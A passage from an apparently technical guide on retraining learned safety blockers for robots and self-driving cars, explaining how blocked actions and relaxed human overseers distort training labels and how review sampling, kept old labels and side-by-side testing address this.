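| Liu and colleagues | Interventions by robot operators | Looks 10 steps ahead | Interventions and, separately, task success |
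| Römer and colleagues | Successful runs | As early as possible during the run | Task success |

None of these four scores directly measures danger. For a blocker, the closest substitute would be to run the classifier on staged or simulated hazards and measure how long before the point of no return it gives a warning.

### What changes once the blocker is running

A working blocker changes the training data for the next one. When it stops a dangerous action, the overseer has no reason to intervene, so the action gets no human label. If the logging program records "did not intervene" anyway, the next blocker will learn that the action was safe.

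Suppose a new log of 100,000 actions contains 500 dangerous ones, all similar, and the blocker stops 450 of them. The overseers see only the other 50. They used to mark 80% of dangerous actions, but they have come to rely on the blocker and now mark half, so the new log contains 25 marks. The old log contained 400 marks for 500 such actions. The table shows the score these actions would get after retraining.

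| Training data | Share marked | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Old log only | 400 of 500 | 0.80 |
| New log only, blocked actions labelled safe | 25 of 500 | 0.05 |
| Both logs, blocked actions labelled safe | 425 of 1,000 | 0.43 |
| Both logs, blocked actions left out | 425 of 550 | 0.77 |

If blocked actions were counted as safe, a blocker trained on both logs and using a threshold of 0.5 would let all of these dangerous actions through. Keeping the old labels would not prevent this unless the team also treated blocked actions separately.

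The opposite shortcut, labelling every blocked action unsafe, trains the next version of the blocker on the current version's mistakes. If the current version stopped 1,000 safe actions as well as the 450 dangerous ones, most of these labels would be wrong, and the next version would learn to block such safe actions with more confidence.

Relaxed overseers also make the blocker look better than it is. When they marked 80% of dangers, the 50 that the blocker let through would have led to 40 interventions. Now that they mark only half, the same 50 lead to 25. A team that counts interventions would see a drop of more than a third, although the blocker misses as many dangers as before.

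The robot monitor of Liu and colleagues has a similar gap in its labels. After the first round, people watched the robot only when the monitor alerted them. If the monitor missed a problem, the step went into the next training set with no intervention recorded, just like a step that a person had watched and accepted. Success rates still rose from the second round to the third in all four tasks, so the gap did no visible harm. But the test was short, and mistakes in these tasks were fairly easy to correct.

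The effect is easier to see in a system that adjusts its alarm directly in response to the overseer. In FIRE, the failure predictor of Ablett and colleagues, the robot halts after *β* consecutive scores below 0.5, where a low score means its behaviour doesn't resemble an expert's. If the operator rejects the alarm, *β* increases and alarms become rarer. If the operator has to stop the robot without an alarm, *β* decreases. With equal steps in both directions, *β* settles where false alarms are as frequent as the missed failures the operator notices. An operator who notices only half the missed failures will end up with twice as many missed failures as false alarms.

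FIRE does have the advantage that every alarm produces a human judgement, because the robot halts and a person says whether it was about to fail. A car in traffic can't wait for that judgement, but reviewers can make it later.

### Updating the blocker

The log should also record each block with its score, the threshold and the blocker's version. Reviewers can then judge whether the block was correct, and engineers can use counterfactual replay to estimate what would have happened without it. Until they have done so, the blocked action should stay out of the training data.

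Reviewers should see samples of both blocked and passed actions. Suppose the blocker stopped 1,450 actions in the new log. The reviewers check 200 of them and find that 62 blocks were justified, which suggests about 450 justified blocks overall (plausible range 360 to 540). They also check 400 of the 2,000 highest-scoring passed actions and find 8 dangerous ones, which suggests about 40 in that group. They then check a random 1,000 of the remaining 96,550 actions and find no dangerous ones. As many as 290 could still remain in that group, so the team also needs staged hazards.

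The old labels should stay in the training data, because they contain dangers that the overseers now rarely see. Both Liu teams whose robots learned over several rounds retrained them on both old and new data. Storage may become a problem in the long run. In Sirius, Liu and colleagues found that a robot performed as well or better with a memory only 15% of the full size. But they measured how well the robot did its task, and a team that discarded a blocker's training data in the same way could lose the only example of a rare danger. It is safer to keep all the unsafe examples and discard some of the uneventful ones.

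Old labels also need the corrections that applied when overseers made them. The team should repeat the delay measurement once overseers are used to the blocker, using a simulator or a closed track where the blocker sometimes fails without warning. Suppose the average delay in the braking example has risen from 1.0 to 1.4 seconds, with the same spread. The shortest useful look-back window then grows from 0.36 to about 0.76 seconds. The new labels need this longer window, but applying it to the old ones would mark states from before anyone could see the obstacle as unsafe.

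Before replacing the old blocker with the new one, the team should test both on the same hazards and compare their results for each hazard type.

| Hazard | Missed by the old blocker | Missed by the new blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicle | 2 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Vehicle cutting in | 10 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Total | 12 of 100 | 10 of 100 |

The total has improved, but the new blocker has become worse at recognising stopped vehicles. This could happen if the old blocker had prevented most approaches to stopped vehicles, leaving few in the new log. The team should find the missing examples and retrain the blocker. Each test should include some new hazards, because repeated tuning on the same set makes the results look too good.

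The new blocker can then run in the background for a trial period, scoring every action while the old blocker still decides what to stop. Cases where the two disagree are especially useful to review, because one of them is probably wrong. The trial also leaves some cases untested. When the old blocker stops an action, the car takes a different course, so the team can't observe how the new blocker would have handled what came next if the action had gone ahead.
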